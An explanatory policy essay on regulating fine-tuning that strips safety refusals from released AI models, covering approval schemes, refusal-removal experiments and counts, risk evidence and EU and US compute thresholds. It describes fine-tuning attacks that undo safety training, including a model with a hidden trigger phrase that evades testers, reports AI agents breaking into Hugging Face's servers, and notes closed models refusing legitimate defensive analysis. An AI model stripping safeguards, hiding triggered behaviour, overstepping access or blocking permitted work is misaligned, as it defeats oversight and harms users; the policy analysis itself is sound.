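# Regulating fine-tuning that removes safety refusals from released AI models

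## What an approval covers when anyone can modify the model

Companies that build large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as questions about making weapons. Since 2023, a number of researchers and heads of AI companies have proposed that the most capable models should also need government permission before release, much as new drugs do. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model to refuse weapons questions and submits it to a regulator, which approves it after the model refuses every such question in testing. The company then puts the model online for anyone to download, and within a day a stranger posts a retrained copy that refuses nothing. It is unclear whether the regulator's approval covers that copy.

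If an approval covers only the exact model that the testers examined, a version modified by a stranger is unapproved, and the regulator needs another rule to make posting it an offence. If the approval also covers later modifications, the regulator has approved versions that its testers never examined.

Apart from the timing, the case is mostly realistic. Peter Garraghan, whose firm Mindgard helps organisations defend their AI systems, claims in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that every downloadable model has a version with its refusals removed. He may be overstating it, but a search for such versions on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, returns more than 8,000 results.

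### Weights, refusals and who can change them

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. During training, the model learns to refuse requests that the developer considers harmful, and this behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Some companies add filters around a model, but these run on the company's own machines and are not included in a download.

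Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a relatively small set of data. Most of it is done for reasons unrelated to refusals. A medical software firm, for example, might fine-tune a general model on clinical text to handle doctors' notes better. Refusal removal here means any change to the weights that makes a model answer requests it was trained to decline, and it can happen by accident. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's safety training. A rule that covers only deliberate removal would therefore miss people who remove refusals by accident.

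An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and its original developer cannot take it back. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that people can copy and redistribute published weights indefinitely, and that licence terms forbidding misuse are often hard to enforce. Weights from a limited release can also spread beyond the intended users. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a licensing proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gives the example of LLaMA, a model whose weights Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. The next month, a Stanford team fine-tuned LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. Stanford's model later went offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but the code and documentation for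 rebuilding it stayed public.

A customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's paid service uploads training data, and the company runs the job on its own machines. The customer can use the resulting model but never receives its weights. The company can read the data beforehand, test the fine-tuned model afterwards and cut the customer off. Williams and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require some of these measures, for instance by obliging the company to watch for training data about chemical or biological weapons and to revoke access when it finds any.

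That control can be evaded. In one experiment that Williams and colleagues describe, researchers used OpenAI's service to covertly fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, despite inspection of the training data and filters on inputs and outputs. Still, a paid service has an identifiable company between the customer and the model, and that company can act on what it learns later. After an open release, the developer can't change the copies people already have.

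### Uncovering an ability and adding one

A model that refuses a question about pathogens may or may not be able to answer it. Removing the refusal exposes any ability the model gained in its original training, but if it has none, its answers won't be useful. Fine-tuning on specialist material, by contrast, can give the model an ability it lacked.

Williams and colleagues treat these as separate routes to greater risk, and the evidence they cite for each is different in kind. On refusals, they cite experiments in which researchers undid safety training at relatively low cost while largely preserving what the model could do. On abilities, they draw on work by Davidson and others, who asked how much extra training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) would be needed to match the gains from various later improvements. Most of the improvements raised benchmark scores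 by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have done, and many by more than a twentyfold increase. Where the improvement was fine-tuning, it typically cost less than 1% of the original training. (Several of the techniques leave the weights alone, such as better prompting or software that lets the model use tools, so the figures aren't a measure of fine-tuning by itself.)

This distinction determines how far an official test still applies after a modification. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposes that developers assess a model both for dangerous capabilities, which could seriously help someone cause mass harm, and for controllability, which can include how reliably it refuses harmful requests. The testers in the invented case checked only refusals, so a regulator can't use their result to judge the stranger's version. If they had measured what the model could do with its refusals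 removed, the result would apply fairly well to that version, because the stranger taught the model nothing new. It would not apply to a version that someone had trained further on a large collection of virology papers. A single fine-tune can both remove refusals and add capabilities, and a regulator cannot tell which it has done by inspecting the new weights.

### What any approval has to define

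*Certified Safe* (2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has agreed, based on experiments, that the product is safe. The report bases this definition on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies types of aircraft. Such a system has four parts: a defined product, a test, a permission and a penalty for acting without permission.

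Under the report's scheme for AI, a developer must obtain authorisation before training a model above some large compute threshold. During training, which is monitored, the regulator writes the requirements for the model and the developer plans an experiment for each one. If the finished model passes, the regulator issues a card listing the conditions for legal deployment and the safety and security measures that must continue afterwards.

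Every part of that procedure depends on identifying the model it covers. The experiments test the behaviour of one set of weights, and the card permits the deployment of one model. Penalising someone for deploying an unapproved model requires deciding whether a given file is the approved model with small changes or a different model. For aircraft and pills, that question usually has an answer, because altering them takes equipment and leaves physical traces.

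American drug approval grew out of a disaster caused by a modification of an accepted product. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company produced a liquid form of sulfanilamide, already a widely used drug for strep throat. The company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance and shipped 633 crates. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This history is a fair argument for making people who modify an approved model seek approval too. However, the FDA was able to send out nearly all its inspectors and retrieve the remaining 234 gallons, and no inspector can retrieve a model file that people have copied to thousands of computers.

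### The trade-off

If the regulator defines the product narrowly, as the weights that the original developer submitted, the work stays manageable. *Certified Safe* lists the small number of models to regulate, a result of the high cost of training them, among the reasons to expect approval to work for AI. But the approval then doesn't cover a version with its refusals removed, which is the one most useful to someone planning a poisoning. The developer has carefully tested only the original, which the poisoner has no reason to use.

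If every fine-tune instead counted as a new product, the rule would cover the stranger's version and a great many others. By early 2025 Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified from earlier ones by individuals, academics, start-ups and multinationals. No regulator could test them all. Williams and colleagues expect the burden to fall hardest on small firms, and they expect some modifiers to ignore the rule if enforcement looks unlikely. Those modifiers would presumably include the people the rule was aimed at.

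A rule somewhere between these has to identify the modifications that matter. Williams and colleagues argue that, ideally, a modifier should be regulated only if the change is likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and a duty on the modifier would meaningfully reduce that risk. This is sensible but close to circular, because the rule is supposed to trigger the test that shows whether a change has raised risk that far. A workable rule must use a criterion that is easier to observe but a less exact guide to danger.

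One solution could be to stop the release of weights. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, sets out the options: prohibiting wide distribution, widening access in stages, having an agency review and approve a model's licence before the weights are released, or deciding who may fine-tune. NTIA also gives two objections: restrictions would reduce outside scrutiny and research, and the risk would persist if other countries able to build such models let them circulate. The second objection is strong because Chinese developers already publish very capable open-weight models.

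Refusals also interfere with legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models had misidentified its analysis as an attack, CBS News reports. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that for safeguards he thought the opposite was at least as likely. Both views may be right about different models, so a rule on modification has to work even when regulators can't tell in advance which view will be right about the next model.

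### Who could bear the duty

The law could place a duty on any of four parties. The modifier made the change and is the natural person to answer for it, but may be anonymous, abroad or unaware of having weakened the model's refusals. The original developer is easy to find, usually rich, and in full control of the model until release, but it cannot foresee every later modification, and after an open release it cannot stop one. A host, meaning a service such as Hugging Face that stores models and offers them for download or use, can remove a model from its own site without establishing who made it. The fourth party is the person who uses a model to cause harm. Courts can punish that person without deciding what counts as a new model, which is an advantage, but the punishment comes only after the harm, a serious drawback when the harm could involve a biological weapon.

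These choices can be combined. Williams and colleagues think it will be necessary to give original developers some duty to reduce the risks from later modification, and that duties on modifiers may also be justified where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

### From the 2023 proposals to late 2026

Early calls for licensing were aimed mainly at the original developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate panel in May 2023 that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities, according to The Washington Times (2023). He preferred a capability threshold to one based on computing power. Taken literally, his test would also cover a version modified by a stranger, since it can do whatever the original could, but it doesn't settle who would apply for the licence.

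Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, complained in a passage quoted in *Frontier AI Regulation* that developers were open-sourcing trained models that others could then misuse. He wanted government to be able to say that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world". *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July, proposed a licence for wide deployment of frontier models and possibly another for developing them, reserved for the highest-risk activities. It also anticipated later changes to models, and called for outside experts to be able to assess a proposed change before it took effect. That works when the person planning the change has to seek approval. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell took up the comparison with drug regulation in "An FDA for AI?", a conference paper on the pitfalls and plausibility of approval regulation. Williams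 and colleagues list it among the works suggesting that modification may need measures of its own.

In late 2026 the United States has no licensing statute for AI models. An executive order of June provides for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days and expressly disclaims mandatory licensing (HSF Kramer, 2026). In Congress, a leading sponsor was still rewriting one of the main bills in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The administration has gone further in practice than the order provides. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, reported that it had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models on 12 June and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. By mid-October the administration had still not published its framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions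 About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists the question of which models the framework covers as unanswered, so outsiders cannot tell whether a modified copy of a covered model would also be covered.

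## How cheaply refusals are removed, and how much danger that adds

Researchers and journalists have measured quite well how easily people can remove a model's refusals, but they know much less about how much extra harm this makes possible. A rule on modified models depends on both. If removal took months of expert work, an approval based on the model's refusals would still hold for most copies in circulation. And if people with modified copies could do no more harm than people with a search engine, regulators could leave those copies alone.

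### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models whose developers had put a lot of work into refusals: GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its machines, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of requests whose answers got the top score.

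| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that no moderation tool flagged (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| A popular harmless dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Another popular harmless dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting values differ because the researchers gave the models different standing instructions with each set of training data.)

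Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples removed its refusals almost as effectively as using a hundred, and OpenAI charged them less than $0.20 to do it. Safety training, they say, uses thousands or even millions of examples. The fee excludes the team's time and knowledge, so it understates the cost of the first attempt, but it is a reasonable guide to the cost of a repeat. OpenAI screened the data that customers uploaded but flagged none of the hundred harmful examples. The researchers told the company about their results before publishing, and it may have tightened its checks afterwards, although other researchers later got past such checks when fine-tuning GPT-4.

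The harmless datasets are the awkward case for a regulator. Developers use them to make a model more helpful, but after this fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to between a quarter and a third of the harmful requests, up from about one in twenty. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief on the results, describes a hypothetical customer who builds a school app this way and never notices that the safeguards have weakened. Such a customer has no bad intent and, as far as they know, nothing to declare. It is also unclear whether a model that still refuses most harmful requests, but fewer than before, should count as having had its refusals removed. A rule would need a cut-off for the share of worst-kind answers, somewhere between 5% and 90%, and the data don't suggest where to put it.

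The averages also hide differences between kinds of harm. After fine-tuning on harmless data, both models' safeguards weakened more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects. A regulator who cares mainly about biological weapons would therefore have to test for those separately.

Testing a fine-tuned model may also fail to reveal that its refusals have been removed. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave answers with the highest harmfulness score to only 4.2% of the plain test requests, which looks close to the original model's rate. When they added a phrase to the requests that only the modifier would know, the share rose to 63.3%. An inspector without the phrase would probably have approved the model.

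Henderson and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning reveals behaviour that was already in the model and adds nothing new. This is an inference, but a good one, because the team never trained the models on most of the tasks the models later performed, and ten examples are far too few to teach a model to write malware. The experiments didn't measure how dangerous the revealed behaviour is. GPT-4 judged whether an answer broke the companies' policies, and an answer can do that while being useless to a criminal. By current standards, neither model would be much help with anything difficult.

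### Speed and numbers in 2026

In May 2026, Financial Times journalists used free software to remove the refusals from Llama 3.3, a later Meta model, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the story. The modified model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to answer. In further tests with Alice, an AI safety company, modified versions of several developers' models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

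Journalists are a better guide than AI researchers to how much skill it now takes to remove refusals. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that this used to take a more informed and persistent person but is now much easier for an average one. Google didn't dispute the finding and called refusal removal "a known technical challenge facing all open models". As in 2023, though, the testers showed only that the models would answer, not that they would give a poisoner correct information he couldn't have found in a library.

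The software's developer claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 modified models since its release in 2025, and have downloaded those models 13 million times. He also says he removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and he has an obvious interest in large ones. The download figure is a poor measure of the number of users, since one person can download many models, or the same model many times. The 90-minute claim is easier to believe, given what the journalists managed in ten minutes. If it is true, no regulator could review a modified version before it starts to circulate.

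Counts from Hugging Face also suggest that models with their refusals removed have become much more common. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR story carried by WXXI News, reports that over 6,000 models there carry the label for one common kind of refusal removal. There were about 600 in 2024, and a roughly tenfold rise in about two years is hard to explain away. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 in July under three different labels. CBS News's figure of more than 8,000, from about the start of October, comes from a plain search for one word. Because each count used a different method, together they can't show how fast the number grew over the summer.

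All of these counts rely on how uploaders label their models. They probably include many near-duplicates, such as the same modified model in several file formats. They also leave out models that lost their refusals by accident, like those in the harmless-data experiments, because nobody knew to label them. Even so, 8,000 is less than 1% of the 900,000 or more models that Hugging Face hosted in early 2025. A rule that covered only openly labelled refusal removal would apply to far fewer models than one that covered every fine-tune, at least for as long as uploaders kept using the labels.

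Running a modified model is a separate expense. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now run one at home. That is true of small models, but Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of the more capable ones need specialised hardware. Such a laptop therefore can't usually run the most dangerous models. However, SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, reports that a company now sells access through a web browser to large open-weight models with their refusals removed, including a version of GLM-5.3, a recent model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Its customers need no special hardware or skill.

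### Marginal risk

A modified model can give alarming answers and still add little danger, if the person asking could have got the same help elsewhere. The usual term for what it does add is marginal risk: the extra harm people can do with the model, compared with what they could do using search engines, other models and the expertise they already have. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 5 in 100 determined amateurs would succeed at some harmful project with the internet alone, and 6 in 100 with a model that never refuses. The marginal risk is then one extra success for every hundred people who try. (If the model also tempts more people to try, the total harm goes up by more than that, and a comparison of success rates will miss it.)

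Even if the original model has the relevant knowledge, removing its refusals adds danger only when the user can act on the answer and couldn't have found it as easily elsewhere. A demonstration in which the modified model answers a harmful request shows only that it no longer refuses.

Refusals often fail even when nobody changes the model's weights. Mindgard spent a week on Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and got it to produce dangerous material on terrorism, cyberattacks and biological weapons without retraining it, according to CBS News. People can also persuade closed models to drop their refusals, but the developer of a closed model can watch for this. Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported the accounts. Someone who runs a downloaded model escapes such monitoring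 whether or not anyone has removed its refusals. So part of the danger that people attribute to refusal removal comes from open release, and a rule aimed only at people who modify models would not address that part.

How much danger a model without refusals adds depends on what a regulator compares it with. A strong one may add a lot compared with a search engine, but almost nothing compared with the thousands of such models already online, unless it is more capable than they are. A regulator who always compared the newest model with the last one could approve a long series of increases in danger, each too small to object to. The search engine is the better baseline for deciding whether to have a rule at all. The models already available are probably the fairer baseline for deciding whether to pursue a particular modifier, although every modifier could then argue that someone else had already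 done the damage.

Evidence of real misuse is anecdotal so far. WXXI News reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, and that a user of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls was recommended refusal-removal software. Neither case shows that the model made a crime possible. The lack of worse cases does not prove much either, because people run these models on private machines and the developer has no records of their use.

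Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, worries less about the information modified models provide than about their encouraging people to commit violence. He has watched such models respond to a bomb plot with enthusiasm, which a search engine doesn't do, and he fears the effect on an isolated person. If he is right, studies that measure only what people learn from a model will understate the danger, but this is his impression and he offers no measurements.

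### A laboratory test with novices

The most direct evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone received goals without protocols, and safety training but no instruction in using the equipment.

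Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) formed the core sequence. Four of the participants with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed the sequence.

This result doesn't rule out that the models helped. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut a novice's chances by about three quarters or multiplied them by about 2.6. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they estimate they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

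The partial results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, though it makes better use of the data.

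The trial also doesn't show how much danger removing refusals adds, because Hong and colleagues compared working with AI to working without it, and nobody used a model with its refusals removed. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies add around a model. They probably still had their trained refusals, but the harmless stand-in tasks may rarely have triggered them. At most, the result gives a rough idea of how much a cooperative model from mid-2025 could help a beginner.

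Written tests suggest a much larger effect. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceed them by up to 60%. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why their own results differ from such scores. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups in their study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

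If a lack of hands-on skill is what holds novices back, removing refusals helps them little. It might do more for a trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge, but the study included no such person. Models have also improved since the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of worst-case risk, partly because better tools and more practised users could change the result. Their participants also didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would stop some real attackers with or without AI.

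### Cyberattacks and the gap behind closed models

Computer attacks need no laboratory, and a model can carry out much of the work itself. The danger here depends on how open-weight models compare with the best closed ones, which are usually more capable. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, anyone can use that ability without a developer's supervision.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag behind the frontier at 4 to 7 months. The institute gave models 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The institute also tested the models on simulated networks, including one that requires a 32-step attack estimated to take a human expert 20 hours. On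 that network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. For open-weight models from January to September 2025, the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

AISI treats the network result as the weaker of the two because it rests on fewer tests and the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since its staff made no special effort to get the most out of them. It cautions that the estimate covers only cyber skills and can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A later result suggests they hadn't yet done so. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model, and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber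 tasks, The Decoder reports.

The 4 to 7 months measure how far open-weight developers trail closed ones, not how long refusals last. A dangerous cyber ability that first appears in a closed model becomes available to the public without supervision perhaps half a year later, when an open-weight model catches up. If that model refuses to use the ability, it delays a determined attacker by only a few more minutes or hours. On this rough comparison, nearly all of the time defenders have to prepare comes from the lag in capability, and a regulator who approved the open-weight model because it refused attack requests would add very little to it.

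Some of these models hardly refuse such requests even before they are modified. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally declined AISI's short tasks, but the testers got past its refusals with little effort. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the development or use of attacks. For cyber tasks, then, there can be little practical difference between an approved original and a modified copy, because the original already does what the modifier would want. A licensing rule that applied only to refusal removal would not cover the original.

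Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but at that price an attacker, or a company testing its own defences, can afford many failed attempts.

### Defensive uses

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of refusals hindering a defender. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, its staff had to give a model large quantities of real attack commands. Closed models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of this work. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what they say would normally take days. The attackers' data, including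 stolen passwords and keys, never left the company.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a reason to tell the story this way, but the details are specific and Anthropic's models did refuse. It is less clear what the case shows about removing refusals, because the company names the standard release of GLM-5.2 and doesn't mention any modification. It needed a model it could run privately that would handle attack material, and an unmodified open-weight model met both needs. The company adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

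SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws on it to advise companies to test their commercial model on real malicious material before an emergency, and to keep an open-weight model available in case the commercial one refuses. This seems sensible, and no one would need to remove refusals as long as some capable open-weight models keep refusing as little as GLM-5.2 did. If developers trained those models to refuse more, perhaps to win an approval, defenders would have more reason to use copies with the refusals removed.

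Schwartz, whose company tests models for dangerous behaviour, told NPR that models without refusals are useful for catching criminals and for security research, and Hunter suggests that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The company that rents out such models argues that defenders have to reproduce an attacker's behaviour to prepare for it. SC Media reports that some security firms find the models valuable for advanced testing, while others would rather fine-tune an ordinary model for the purpose. The rental company lets customers add their own restrictions and says it is working on ways to prevent violence. It has not yet introduced robust identity checks, so it cannot reliably tell defenders from attackers.

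## Deciding what is a new model by training compute

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), to decide which modifications matter. Under a compute test, a fine-tuned model legally becomes a new model, with its own responsible developer, once the extra training reaches a set number of operations. Someone who uses fewer operations has no duties as a developer.

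Using training compute to decide what counts as a new model works reasonably well when a company trains a published model for months on its own data, but it works badly for refusal removal, which cost Qi and colleagues less than $0.20.

### The European Union's one-third line

The most detailed compute test for modified models comes under the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models (those with a wide range of uses, such as large language models) began to apply in August 2025. These duties fall on a model's "provider", roughly whoever develops the model and first supplies it in the EU under their own name, and they don't include seeking approval before release. As in an approval system, though, someone has to decide when a person who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The Act's preamble allows for this possibility, but the Act does not specify when it happens.

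The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, fills that gap in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines treat a modifier as a provider only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is capable enough to pose this risk.

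A modifier can't easily tell whether a change is significant in this sense, so the Commission adds an "indicative criterion", which is met if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission expects a model modified on that scale to behave quite differently and to have been trained on a lot of new data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission also thinks its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how the risk would change.

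If a modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3×10²⁴. For any other model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP. The Commission generally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP.

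The European Commission treats the original developer differently. If the developer changes its own model after the main training run, whether before or after release, the result counts as the same model, even if the further training uses more than a third of the original compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text states this explicitly. In a later FAQ, the Commission explains that developers constantly make small changes to released models, that it is hard to say which matter, and that a single rule gives legal certainty.

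The original developer still has duties for as long as the model is in use, and for a systemic-risk model these include continuously assessing and reducing the risk. If the developer itself published a version that refused less, it would have to assess that version as part of the same model. However, models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027, and the Commission accepts that this grace period may cover a "release" made today if it descends from an old enough training run. A developer could therefore publish a new version with weaker refusals in late 2026 and have no duties under these rules for several months.

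When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through a company's paid service, either the customer or the company could count as the modifier. The Commission decides such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. The company keeps the weights, which favors treating it as the modifier. If so, the one-third threshold would be irrelevant to fine-tuning through a paid service, and the company's existing duties would cover any weakening of the refusals.

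### What a modifier who crosses the line must do

For most models the duties are light. The modifier has to document the change, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. These duties cover only the modification and the data used for it. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Someone who releases the modified model free of charge under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the data summary. A regulator could not tell from any of this whether the modified model still refuses dangerous requests.

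If the original is a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified model is one too, and the modifier takes on the full set of safety duties. These include notifying the Commission within two weeks, testing the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to recall a model.

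A provider must also supply the model "in the course of a commercial activity". That phrase can include giving a model away, but it is doubtful whether it covers an anonymous hobbyist who posts a modified model and runs no business.

### Revisions in 2026

The one-third threshold appears unchanged so far in 2026. The Commission's answers still described it in the same terms in late April, and its publication page for the guidelines still showed the original date of 18 July 2025 at the start of May. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July, gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models. These are probably mistakes rather than signs of a new edition, because the figures and deadlines in the update match the 2025 text. None of the AI Act amendments it lists as taking effect that month concerns people who modify general-purpose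 models.

The fallback numbers may change. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note lists a review of the compute thresholds among the year's priorities. If the Commission raised the 10²⁵ threshold, the fallback for systemic-risk models would rise with it, because it is defined as a third of that threshold.

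### A worked example

The compute needed to train a model is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is a count of the work per weight. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the weight should change. The Commission gives this formula for dense models, meaning those that use all their weights on every token. Many recent large models use only some of their weights at a time, and for those P should be the number in use.

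Suppose a developer trained a dense model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens. That took 6 × 10¹² × 2×10¹³, or 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold of one third of the training compute would be 4×10²⁵ FLOP. If someone then fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 80 novels, this takes 6×10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 1/670,000 of the threshold.

P is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out and the one-third line becomes a limit on the number of training tokens. To become the provider of this model, a modifier would have to train it on about 6.7 trillion tokens. Ten million tokens is a generous allowance for removing refusals, since ten examples were nearly enough in the 2023 experiments. One pass through ten examples of 500 tokens each would use less than a billionth of the compute needed to reach the line.

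A compute line low enough to cover refusal removal would also cover nearly all ordinary fine-tuning, because removing refusals is among the modifications that need the least compute. To catch the 10-million-token fine-tune, regulators would have to set the line at about one two-millionth of the original compute. If the medical software firm trained the same model on a billion tokens of clinical notes, it would be a hundred times over that line, although it had no interest in refusals and may not have affected them much.

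The one-third line also misses many changes that add abilities. Williams and colleagues reported that improvements made by fine-tuning typically use less than 1% of the original training compute. For this model, 1% is 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/33 of the line. A virology fine-tune that made an official capability test out of date could easily fall below the line.

### American thresholds

California's SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models, used a fixed amount of compute instead of a fraction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Fine-tuning a model covered by the bill would have produced a new covered model if it took at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result would have been a derivative of the original, and the original developer would have kept some responsibility for it.

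California's bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Europe's threshold, a third of the original training compute, would have been above California's 3×10²⁵ for every model at that scale. The gap would have been slight at first and widened as models grew. The difference is too small to matter for refusal removal, as the table shows for the trillion-weight model.

| Line | FLOP | Multiple of the 10-million-token fine-tune |
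|---|---|---|
| EU, a third of the original compute | 4×10²⁵ | about 670,000 |
| SB 1047 | 3×10²⁵ | 500,000 |
| EU fallback for systemic-risk models | 3.3×10²⁴ | about 56,000 |
| 1% of the original compute | 1.2×10²⁴ | 20,000 |

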